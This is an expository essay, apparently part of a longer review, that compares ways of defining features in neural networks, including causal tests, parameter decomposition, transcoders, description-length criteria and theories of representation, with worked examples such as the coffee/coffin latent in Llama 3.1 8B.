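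The definition becomes circular if we decide which effect is the right one only after seeing the effect. Suppose we add a direction to a model's activations, see that the model starts to mention bridges, and conclude that the direction is a feature for bridges. We could have chosen a label to fit any other effect in the same way. The experiment gives us a hypothesis, but to test it we have to predict the result of a new experiment before running it.

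A less serious limitation is that someone has to propose the property, and for causal abstraction also the program, because the definition, like a probe, can only be used to test candidates. Several incompatible sets of features may also satisfy the definition, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that many algorithms can match the same network.

The causal definition gives us a way to judge "cat plus car". Suppose a layer represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "car" along (0, 1). We take a picture of neither and replace its component along the mixture (0.71, 0.71) with the component from a picture of a cat. This gives (0.5, 0.5), or half a cat and half a car. In a network that names the object, the mixture fails the test, because the response matches neither the response to a cat nor the response to a car. But if the next layer adds the two numbers to decide whether a picture shows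 either object, the total is 1, the same as for a real cat. The mixture then passes, even though the activations and the statistics of the pictures are the same in both networks.

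## Is a feature a unit of the network's own algorithm?

The two networks that process pictures of cats and cars have identical activations and differ only in what the next layer does with them, so perhaps we should look for features in the calculation itself. A feature would then be a quantity that the network uses as a unit when computing its output from its input, like a variable in a computer program.

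Engineers face a similar problem when they study software without its source code. A programmer writing a payroll program gives its variables names such as "hours" and "rate". A compiler then turns the program into machine instructions that move numbers between memory locations, and usually discards the names. An engineer can still recover many of the variables by tracing which instructions write and read each number. The memory location alone does not reliably identify a variable, because a compiler may reuse one location for several variables, much as a network may use one neuron for several properties.

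Sharkey and colleagues describe the same three steps for reverse engineering an engine, a program or a network: take it apart, propose a function for each part, and test the proposals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes language models as programs written in "neural code". But there is a right answer about a compiled program's variables, even if its source code has been lost, because that code once existed. A network never had source code, and training may have produced something that doesn't divide into units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a network uses different parts of its machinery on different inputs. They write that otherwise nobody could break it into separate functional units.

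### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that sparse autoencoders and similar methods were likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations help us describe patterns in a layer's activation vectors, while features of the model are the quantities its computation uses. We can define features of the model more precisely by drawing a graph with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another. The features of the model are the ones that give the simplest graph, with few lines and separate groups of nodes for separate tasks.

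The two kinds of feature can differ because data contain patterns that a network ignores. Suppose every training input is a point (*x*, *y*) on a circle of radius 5, such as (3, 4), and the network calculates 2*x* + *y*. Anyone who plotted the activations would see the circle and might take it for a feature. But the network does not use the relationship between *x* and *y*, and it would process (3, 0), which is not on the circle, in the same way. Real data contain far more patterns than any network can learn to use, and many of the unused ones will still be visible in its activations. Fully describing the activations could therefore be harder than describing the network.

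Even when a network uses a pattern, it may divide that pattern differently from an autoencoder. For example, activation vectors might lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An autoencoder with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 short segments, while the network's later layers might read 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely but are much finer in a few places where small differences affect the output. Adding latents wouldn't fix this mismatch, because the activations don't show where those places are. GPT-2 has a curve of this general kind that represents a token's position in the text, though the numbers 500 and 100 are only illustrative.

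A third case is a layer that calculates *x*². Three ReLU neurons can calculate ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(*x* − 2). If the next layer adds the first value to twice each of the others, the result is exactly *x*² for whole numbers from 0 to 3, and at most 0.25 too high in between. For *x* = 3, the activation vector is (3, 2, 1) and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer reads this vector only along the direction (1, 2, 2), so it would also get 9 from (5, 1, 1).

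With ten neurons, the same pattern works up to *x* = 10. The activations then trace a bent path through ten dimensions, but the network uses only their component along one direction. Nothing in the training of a sparse autoencoder on these activations favors the direction for *x*², because the next layer's weights determine that direction.

In this small network, a researcher could find the direction by looking at the weights. This would be much harder if a layer with 40,000 neurons calculated 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, because the functions would have to share neurons. An autoencoder might then find latents that seem to relate to particular tasks, because the activations for each task occupy a small subspace of their own. But few of the latents would line up with the directions that the next layer reads, and the connections between layers would look far more complicated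 than they are.

These thought experiments show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. The autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained on sentences about Mary and John allowed some effective edits, so latents can be close enough to the network's own variables to be useful. But the thought experiments show that accurate reconstruction and good labels can't establish that a latent is a unit of the network's algorithm.

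### Dictionaries that take account of computation

One remedy is to train a dictionary on its downstream effects. Researchers insert the autoencoder's reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers, and penalise changes in the final output instead of errors in the reconstruction. In the *x*² example, this end-to-end training would penalise errors along (1, 2, 2) and ignore errors perpendicular to it. However, later layers may produce the same output from the reconstructed activations through computations that the original network doesn't use.

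A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Each latent reads along one direction of the input and writes along one direction of the output, so it describes a small step of computation as well as a pattern. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can write to several later layers.

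Researchers use these latents to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model reached its answer to one prompt. Each node is an active latent, and each line shows how strongly one latent influenced another. Bushnaq and colleagues find these graphs useful for following information through a model, but point out that they are not the model's algorithm. We can't calculate the output from the graph alone, because a line gives the size of an influence but not the rule that connects the two nodes. Researchers also usually measure influence from gradients, which can underestimate it.

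A deeper problem is that a transcoder can represent computations the original layer couldn't perform, because it is a new network with its own architecture, often much wider than the layer it imitates. Suppose a layer only rotates its input. A transcoder can imitate this single operation with ever more latents, each specialised for a narrower set of inputs. The list of steps then grows with the size of the dictionary, even though the layer's computation is unchanged.

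### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing the network's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and look for several lists of the same length that add up to it. They call each one a parameter component, and want the components to meet three conditions:

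- *Faithfulness*: together, the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: the network needs as few components as possible to process any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little machinery as possible.

The simplest kind of component reads along one direction and writes along another. Suppose it reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0.6, 0.8). Given the input (5, 2), it measures 5 and writes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Given (0, 2), it measures 0 and writes nothing, so we could delete it without affecting how the network handles that input. Braun and colleagues expect knowledge to work in a similar way. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, we should be able to remove some component, perhaps spread over several layers, without any effect unless the model needs that fact.

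They then define features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has machinery dedicated to that combination. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand the property, and it doesn't refer to neurons in a larger network. But they say the components themselves are better thought of as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" than as representations of the input. In the software comparison, the method recovers instructions, and we have to infer the variables from what the instructions read and write.

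To apply the method, we need to know which components a given input requires. Braun and colleagues estimated this from gradients and chose in advance how many components could be active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both steps with a test based on removal. For each component and input, a small added network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

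*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the component stays as it is. If *g* is 0, it may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalises changes to the network's output, and also penalises high values of *g*, so a component should count as important only when the network needs it.

The random numbers rule out explanations that are only lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, with weights chosen to give the right output for that input alone. If we ran only the important component each time, these components would seem to explain the network perfectly. But when *r* is random, many of the other components are partly switched on too, and they make the output wrong.

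### Results in toy models

Researchers first tested these methods on small networks whose workings they mostly knew, including the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. The 2025 stochastic method had 20 components available for the matrix that stores the features and used five, one for each feature. When the researchers added a middle layer that passes its input on unchanged, the method used two components for that layer, the fewest that can add up to it.

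In a harder task, a network had to calculate *x* + ReLU(*x*) separately for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues found one component per input in the weights leading into the neurons. They found the same when they divided the 50 neurons between two layers, though more of the components handled two inputs at once. No single neuron corresponds to any of these calculations, so splitting up the weights explains this network much more clearly than listing its neurons does.

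In the weights leading out of the neurons, Braun and colleagues had also found about 100 components, but Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 that are nearly always needed together and so act as a single unit. They think the earlier answer was wrong because of a poorly chosen number of active components. This is plausible, since the newer decomposition matches the network's weights more closely. However, they had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect, so this part of the experiment couldn't test the method against a known algorithm. The disagreement also shows that the units researchers find can depend on a setting, even in a very small network.

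### Decomposing language models

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version of the method minimises five quantities, each with its own weight:

- the change in output when an adversary removes unimportant components in the most damaging way it can find;
- the change in output when the removals are random;
- the total importance of all components;
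- an extra penalty on components that are important for many inputs, meant to separate mechanisms that happen to fit into one component;
- the size of whatever remains of the original weights after subtracting all the components.

They allowed for up to 38,912 components but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Some respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as the first character of an emoticon. Two others, which help the model attend to recent tokens, are important for more than 96% of tokens, so these two look much more like general-purpose instructions than properties of the input. The researchers also traced how the model predicts a closing angle bracket. Removing two components lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.046.

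If the components are real units of the algorithm, allowing more of them shouldn't change how many the method uses. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number available from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (they counted slightly differently here). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every latent they had, whether that was 4,000 or 32,000. The stable count is an advantage over methods whose list of features grows with the dictionary, but it doesn't prove that the components are the right ones, since a method could find the same number of wrong ones each time.

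Other results suggest that the decomposition is incomplete. When the model ran with only the components marked as important, it predicted about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. It is also worrying that the adversary could greatly change the model's predictions by removing only components marked as unimportant. The KL divergence between the predictions before and after removal, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to choose what to remove and 40.2 when it had 320.

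Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this but don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits the model is hardly using. They have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough, or to measure how simple a component is. The definition's procedure therefore still depends on judgements about what makes a decomposition good.

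In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a May 2026 post with the same title as the paper, the developers describe their approach as more or less ready for larger models. They had decomposed 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, leaving out the word embeddings. In the comments, one developer expected the method to have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token.

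Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September, tried the method on larger models and compared it with their own, which they call ASPD. ASPD learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of weight components at the same time, and switches each component on only when its partner in the dictionary is active. To measure interpretability, they had a language model pick the odd one out of five passages. They tested one weight matrix in each model:

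| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and is the largest model in this line of work. The largest model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 442,368 components. There they found components for several known steps in how the model processes sentences like the one about Mary and John, including one that responds to repeated names. But another component represented "a token that follows a name", when they had expected something more specific, such as "the token after John".

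The older method's poor scores don't settle which method better finds a network's own steps. Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose a whole model at once, and Cao and colleagues were comparing it with their own competing method. ASPD also drops the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that removing any combination of unimportant components leave the output intact. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because they had mixed or harmful effects on the results, but they were the main reason for thinking that components belong to the network and not just to the method. ASPD also relies on an activation dictionary to decide when each component runs, so it may bring back some of the problems that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

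### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

A network may use its features in ways that no single dictionary can capture. Lucius Bushnaq, who helped to develop parameter decomposition, gives the example of a language model with directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, which also contains 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal direction is therefore a combination of attribute directions. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction, perhaps to decide whether someone with allergies should leave the room.

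Both sets of directions seem to be features of the model, because its circuits use both. But we can't get the activation vector by adding up both sets at the strengths the circuits read. In a version with just two attributes, suppose size is (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and "bear" is (0.6, 0.8). When the model processes text about a bear, its activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). We can describe this as 1 × bear, or as 0.6 × size + 0.8 × furriness. Adding both descriptions together gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the original vector. Halving every strength would correct the total, but then the dictionary would give "bear" a strength of 0.5 while the circuit that reads it gets 1.

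A dictionary of only animals or only attributes makes half of the model look complicated. A circuit that reads size connects to 1,000 items in a dictionary of animals, and a circuit that looks up facts about elephants connects to 50 items in a dictionary of attributes. So even if every feature is a direction and every circuit is simple, there may be no dictionary that makes all the circuits look simple.

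Critics of the example think the attributes are the real features, since the model can't represent an elephant apart from the attributes that elephants usually have. It couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq accepts this limitation but doesn't think it makes the attributes more fundamental. We can also describe every direction in terms of neurons, but that doesn't make neurons the best way to understand the network. In Bushnaq's view, "elephant" is special because some circuits read it.

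Another critic imagined training the model further on the Scrabble scores of animals' names. New circuits might then read an elephant direction that includes the word's score, while older circuits continued to read the original direction. Which direction is the elephant feature? Bushnaq answers that a good method should show both the old and new circuits and two related but distinct directions. This seems right, but it means replacing the single list of features for the whole layer with a list of circuits and the quantities each one reads.

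Parameter decomposition can in principle accommodate this, because its components must add up to the weights, but the features don't have to add up to the activations. One component can read "elephant" while another reads "furriness". Bushnaq suspects that such cases are common in language models, since there is little reason for separate circuits to share a set of directions, but supports this with a thought experiment rather than measurements.

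### Loop counters

A program that repeats a step ten times often uses a counter to track the repetitions. The counter is a variable, but it doesn't represent anything in the program's input. Lewis Smith, whose essay on the strong feature hypothesis uses this example, sees no reason why networks shouldn't have similar variables, unless they can perform only very shallow computations. Intermediate results in a longer calculation, such as those in networks trained on modular addition, can be just as hard to recognise from the input alone.

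Researchers who label latents by looking at the passages that activate them would probably miss a counter, a latent that tracks how far some internal process has got. It might be active on a recipe, a poem and a piece of code that have only the stage of that process in common. They would label it as noise or give it a misleading description. To recognise it, they would have to find the parts of the network that increase it and the parts that stop when it reaches a certain value.

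The computational definition includes the counter as a feature, which is one of its clearest differences from definitions based on human concepts or hidden causes of the data. The proposal by Braun and colleagues doesn't obviously include it, because they define features as properties of the input that activate mechanisms. If the counter's mechanism runs on every input, no particular property activates it. We could say that the counter is part of a mechanism but not a feature, or we could drop the requirement that features belong to the input. The comparison with software is a reason to drop it, since a list of a program's variables would include its counters.

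### Knowledge without a variable

Smith's other objection is that a network can know something without having a variable for it. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who criticised the assumption that a system can compute only with what it explicitly represents. A chess program might store a rule for how knights move, but some process would still have to apply that rule. If that process also needed an explicit rule, another process would have to apply that one. To avoid an endless series of rules, the program must eventually just behave as the rule requires. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

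We may be wrong to look for features first and then the circuits that connect them, because a circuit can work without producing an internal state that represents the knowledge built into it. The same could be true of goals. Many animals behave in ways that spread their genes because evolution has given them many habits that together have this effect. They don't need an internal representation of the goal, so we could search their brains for one without finding anything.

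Parameter decomposition offers a partial answer because it looks for knowledge in the weights as well as the activations. A component of the weights might implement the rule for knights even if the rule never appears as a variable. If removing that component made the program move its knights incorrectly and changed nothing else, we would have found the knowledge without finding an explicit statement of it.

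That answer works only if the knowledge occupies a separable part of the network. If the rule emerges from dozens of habits that the program also uses for other pieces, removing any of them would change much more than its knight moves. The answer also doesn't help with a preference that comes from a long search through possible moves, since the weights may contain only the general search procedure.

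Smith draws a practical distinction between finding examples and giving guarantees. A researcher who finds an explicit variable for deception has learned something useful about a model, whether or not all the model's knowledge takes that form. But a complete list of variables with no entry for deception would not rule out deception, because it could result from many processes that each represent something else.

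## Does the shortest description decide what the features are?

We can write the same activation vectors as sums of items from many different dictionaries, and under several of the definitions so far, researchers have to choose between those dictionaries by judgement. Counting bits might replace some of that judgement. If we define features by compression, the best dictionary is the one that gives the shortest description of the activations, and its items are the features. This idea comes from the minimum description length principle, a general rule in statistics. If a model captures a pattern in the data, we don't have to describe that pattern again for every data point, so better models allow shorter descriptions.

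### Bits for the dictionary and bits for the data

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three bits can pick out one of eight equally likely options, because each answer halves the number of options left. In general, picking out one of *n* such options takes log₂ *n* bits.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains the simplest kind of description, a two-part code, using a sender and a receiver. The sender first transmits a model of the data, then the data encoded with that model. If the model is a dictionary, the total is

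(bits for the dictionary) + (bits for the activation vectors, given the dictionary)

A larger dictionary lengthens the first part, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more.

Suppose the coloured shapes now come in three colours and three shapes, which makes nine equally common kinds of object. Each activation vector has ten numbers and is the sum of one direction for the colour and one for the shape, always at full strength. If we use 8 bits to store each number in the dictionary, each item takes up 80 bits.

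A dictionary with one item for each kind of object takes 9 × 80 = 720 bits, and stating which of the nine items is active takes another log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per image. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes takes only 6 × 80 = 480 bits, but each image has two active items. There are 15 ways to choose two items from six, so if our code allows any pair, each image takes log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits. The six-item dictionary is 240 bits shorter but needs 0.74 more bits per image, so the nine-item dictionary gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 325 images.

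But some of those 15 pairs never occur, because no object is both red and blue. If the sender and receiver agree that every image has exactly one colour and one shape, each image takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the same as with the nine object items. The total description is then 240 bits shorter with the six items, however many images there are.

| Total bits | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
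|---|---|---|---|
| Nine object items | 1,037 | 3,890 | 32,419 |
| Six items, any pair allowed | 871 | 4,387 | 39,549 |
| Six items, one colour and one shape | 797 | 3,650 | 32,179 |
| No dictionary | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |

All three descriptions are far shorter than sending the vectors without a dictionary, which is good evidence that the activations have structure. The evidence for one dictionary over another is much weaker. With 10,000 images, the best description is less than 1% shorter than the next best, and the order of the first two rows depends on the number of images.

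A defender can correctly reply that we should use the best code available, and the third row has the lowest total in every column. But we could write that code only because we knew that the items form two groups with one active item in each. Researchers studying a real layer would have to discover such groups among thousands of items. Until they did, a dictionary of objects could look like the best dictionary.

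### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this principle to sparse autoencoders and called the result MDL-SAEs. The latents' activities are the message, and the receiver needs the decoder to turn them back into activation vectors. The message grows with the amount of data while the decoder stays the same size, so for large datasets they concentrate on the message. Its length for one activation vector is at most about

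*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

where *L*₀ is the number of active latents, *B* is the number of bits for each one's strength, and *D* is the size of the dictionary. One existing autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, with an average of 65 active. With 7 bits for each strength, it needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 coordinates directly, with 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

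The sparsest possible dictionary has a separate latent for every possible input, here every text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking out one text takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied this by the 7 bits for strength. Their formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shorter message, but by much less than they report.

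They acknowledge that the comparison is also slightly unfair to the raw coordinates, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variation. We can estimate the effect by allowing the coordinates the same 7% error. If each coordinate follows a bell curve, the standard formula gives ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits per coordinate, and roughly 1,500 bits for all 768. A cleverer code could shorten the autoencoder's message too, but these figures don't establish that the autoencoder compresses GPT-2's activations much better than the coordinates do.

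To choose a dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues first decide how much error to accept. They train autoencoders of various sizes and sparsities that meet this limit, round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, and keep the autoencoder with the shortest description. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the sparsest dictionaries learned nearly whole digits, while those with many active items learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its items looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

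This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, and nothing in the procedure specifies them. But Ayonrinde and colleagues trained these autoencoders on the images themselves, so the strokes are parts of the data and may not be features of any network that recognizes digits.

### When is it worth splitting a feature?

Larger dictionaries tend to split broad latents into narrower ones, and Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that optimizing for sparsity alone favors this even when it adds nothing. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs, independently. With one latent for each property, an average of 0.2 latents are active per input. With three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", the average falls to 0.19, because an input with both properties activates one latent instead of two. The same happens with any two properties that sometimes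 occur together, so a researcher who cares only about sparsity should always split them.

Description length doesn't always give this answer. If a latent is active with probability *p*, stating whether it is active takes an average of

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. The two latents cost 2*H*(0.1) = 0.938 bits, and the three cost 2*H*(0.09) + *H*(0.01) = 0.954, so splitting makes the description slightly longer. If A and B occurred together in 5% of inputs instead of 1%, the three latents would cost only 0.859 bits and splitting would be worthwhile. That seems reasonable, since a combination that common may deserve its own item.

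However, this calculation encodes each latent separately, which wastes bits when latents exclude one another. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the six colour and shape items take 6*H*(1/3) = 5.51 bits per image, and the nine object items take 9*H*(1/9) = 4.53. The object items give the shorter total description after about 245 images, even though colour and shape are independent. So needless splitting lengthens the description for A and B but eventually shortens it for coloured shapes.

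Description length and sparsity can also favour different descriptions of a hierarchy. Suppose half of all pictures show an animal, and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary autoencoder might learn separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", which take 2*H*(0.25) = 1.62 bits to describe. We could instead state whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, but an average of 0.75 items are active instead of 0.5. Sparsity therefore favours the separate latents, while description length favours the hierarchy. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* likewise concludes that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so split latents are poor evidence that a network lacks the broader concept.

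### Directions, blocks and the permitted error

The shortest description might not use single directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped dictionary directions into blocks that are active or inactive as a unit, and applied this to DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They counted the bits needed to state which blocks are active, the position within each active block and the remaining error. To this they added the bits needed to describe the dictionary, spread over the whole dataset.

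Blocks save bits because we have to name fewer things. Choosing 10 active blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block contained three directions that we had to name separately, choosing 30 directions from 3,000 would take about 239 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to describe, but they need more numbers to specify a position within the block. Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when they allowed each block 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three. If the shortest description decides what the features are, a typical feature of DINOv3 is a small subspace, like the plane that contains the circle of weekdays.

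These counts depend on how much error we accept. To choose a limit, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple readouts still worked. Readouts that classified images or marked out objects worked almost as well as before when the rounded activations kept 80% of the variation, but estimating depth needed about 90%. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at both limits, so that result doesn't depend on which of the two we choose.

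The list of features is more sensitive to how much error we accept. Suppose colour accounts for 90% of the variation in the coloured-shape activations and shape for 10%. If we accept a 20% error, three colour items are enough, which takes 240 bits plus 1.58 per image, and shape is no longer a feature. If we accept only 5%, shape is a feature again. A rarely active feature, as one for deceptive behaviour might be, could disappear in the same way because it contributes so little to the total variation. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow the error limit to apply to the model's predictions instead of its activations. This helps only if the test data include enough cases where the rare feature matters.

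The precision of the dictionary's numbers has a similar effect, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out for neural networks in general. With 16 bits per number instead of 8, the object items would need about 650 images to overtake the colour and shape items in the code that allows any pair. The same paper notes that two-part codes are usually not the shortest available, and that prequential codes avoid describing the model explicitly. A prequential code might be shorter, but it would have no dictionary from which to read the features.

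### What are we compressing?

So far we have looked for the shortest description of a network's activations. If features are units of the network's own algorithm, we should instead look for the simplest description of its computation, which can give different features.

Suppose two networks have identical activations for the nine coloured shapes. In the first, the next layer has a neuron for each colour and each shape. We can describe this with six connections if we use colour and shape items, but we need 18 if we use object items, because each object connects to both its colour and its shape. The second network looks up an arbitrary price for each object. With object items, we list nine prices. With colour and shape items, we have to introduce the nine combinations as an extra step, because adding a number for the colour to a number for the shape allows only five of the nine prices to vary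 freely. The shortest description of the activations is the same for both networks, so it can't match the simplest account of both computations.

Bushnaq and colleagues' method looks for a short description of the parameters that matter for each input. They call this "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation.

Even when we decompose a network's parameters, the components we get depend on how we encode the description. Braun and colleagues consider a network with *C* components, where naming an active component takes log₂ *C* bits and giving its strength takes α bits. If two simple components are both active, describing them separately takes 2 log₂ *C* + 2α bits. Merging them saves log₂ *C* bits because we name only one component. But when only one of the original components is active, we still give both strengths, which wastes α bits.

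Merging two components therefore shortens the description if, among the inputs that need at least one of them, more than a fraction α/(α + log₂ *C*) need both. With 1,024 components, that threshold is 50% if α is 10 and 80% if α is 40. If α is zero, everything merges into a single component, which is the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore use α to set how finely the network is decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar setting to group components and acknowledge that they didn't tune it carefully. They found most components understandable without grouping.

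### The shortest possible program

We could try to avoid these choices by allowing every possible code. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. This length still depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for all data. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings of bits in order and prints the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. But this short program would itself be a description of that string, and it would be much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can therefore find short descriptions, but in general they can't prove that no shorter one exists.

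Even if we could find the shortest program, it might not contain anything we would call a feature. To describe GPT-2's activations on a large collection of text, we could send the network, followed by the text. GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, which take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, and each token then takes at most 16 bits. Beyond about three million tokens, this description is shorter than the autoencoder's, which takes 1,405 bits per token. It also reproduces the activations exactly, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

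Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude descriptions like this by adding a requirement they call independent additivity. We must be able to understand each item separately, so that an explanation of several items together is the sum of their separate explanations. The requirement makes sense for interpretability, but with it we use compression to choose only among descriptions that already have the form we expect features to have.

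### One virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations are compressions that help someone understand. They use the example of a zip file, since compressing a file doesn't usually make it easier to understand.

A companion paper compares the qualities that make one explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity. Ordinary sparse autoencoders aim for the first and MDL-SAEs for the second. The paper credits this change with avoiding undesirable splitting, giving a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and making the explanation unique. These claims seem too strong, since the best dictionary for the coloured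 shapes changes with the code and the number of images. (Ayonrinde also led the work on MDL-SAEs.)

Simplicity is only one of the virtues Ayonrinde and Jaburi list for explanations, and it can conflict with others, such as accuracy. They also want explanations to predict new observations and to be hard to vary, meaning that small changes should make them worse. Dictionaries of latents can be easy to vary. If some latents have little effect on the network's output, we could change them without making the explanation noticeably worse at predicting what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider avoiding this an open problem, even with MDL-SAEs.

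New observations could help us choose a dictionary when the difference in bits is small. Suppose training included no green circles. A dictionary of colours and shapes can still describe one using "green" and "circle", and we would expect the network that reads colours and shapes separately to handle it correctly. A dictionary of the eight objects in the training data has no item for a green circle. That would correctly lead us to expect trouble in the network that looks up prices, since it never learned a price for a green circle.

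## What makes a feature stand for one thing rather than another?

Compression may help us choose a dictionary, but we can't use it to determine what the dictionary's items represent. Researchers usually judge this from the text that activates a latent, and that evidence can be ambiguous. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a latent labelled "references to coffee" that also activates on the word "coffin". We could say that the latent represents coffee and activates on "coffin" by mistake, or that it represents "coffee or coffin" and is correct both times. To choose between these answers, we need a theory of content, which explains why an internal state represents one thing and not another.

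### Coffee, coffins and "coff"

Ronge and colleagues wanted to know how far Anthropic's published results on sparse autoencoders generalise. They studied Llama 3.1 8B using a public set of 32 autoencoders, one per layer, with about 32,000 latents each and labels written by a language model. More than 150 latents had labels that mentioned coffee, and some of these latents behaved as expected. One in layer 18 responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

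The coffin latent, in layer 29, responded to "coffeeshop" and "coffin", but not to the coffee terms in a paragraph about a barista, including "espresso" and "coffee" itself. The way the model divides text into tokens probably explains this. "Coffee" is a single token, while "coffeeshop" and "coffin" both contain the token "coff".

Ronge and colleagues also changed the latent's activity. The model normally completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the latent, it wrote "casket". When they amplified the latent, the model named coffee as its favourite drink, and at the highest setting it began repeating "Coffe". They suggest that the latent refers to the token and not to coffee or coffins. Similarly, a latent labelled "Morocco" also responded to words such as "moral", and amplifying it made the model write about its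 morning. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common such latents are.

We therefore have three candidates for what the coffin latent represents:

| Word | Does the latent respond? | If it represents coffee | If it represents coffee or coffins | If it represents the token "coff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffeeshop | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| coffin | Yes | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
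| coffee | No | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| espresso | No | Miss | Miss | Correct |

The token is the only candidate interpretation under which the latent has no errors. But freedom from error can't be what makes an interpretation correct, because we could interpret any state without error by saying that it stands for any of the things on a list of everything that activates it.

### The disjunction problem

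In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a brain state that becomes active when someone sees a dog. A horse in poor light might also activate it. We would like to call that a mistake, but if the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is correct in both cases. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction joins alternatives with "or").

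The problem also arises when there is no error. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to a brain state. The dog, the light and the image all cause that state, so we need a reason to say that it represents the dog. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from neuroscience. A simple cell in the visual cortex could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or part of a texture, and its correlations with the world fit all three.

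### Information and the learning period

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of information. As *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains, this approach has difficulty accounting for false representations, because information is always true.

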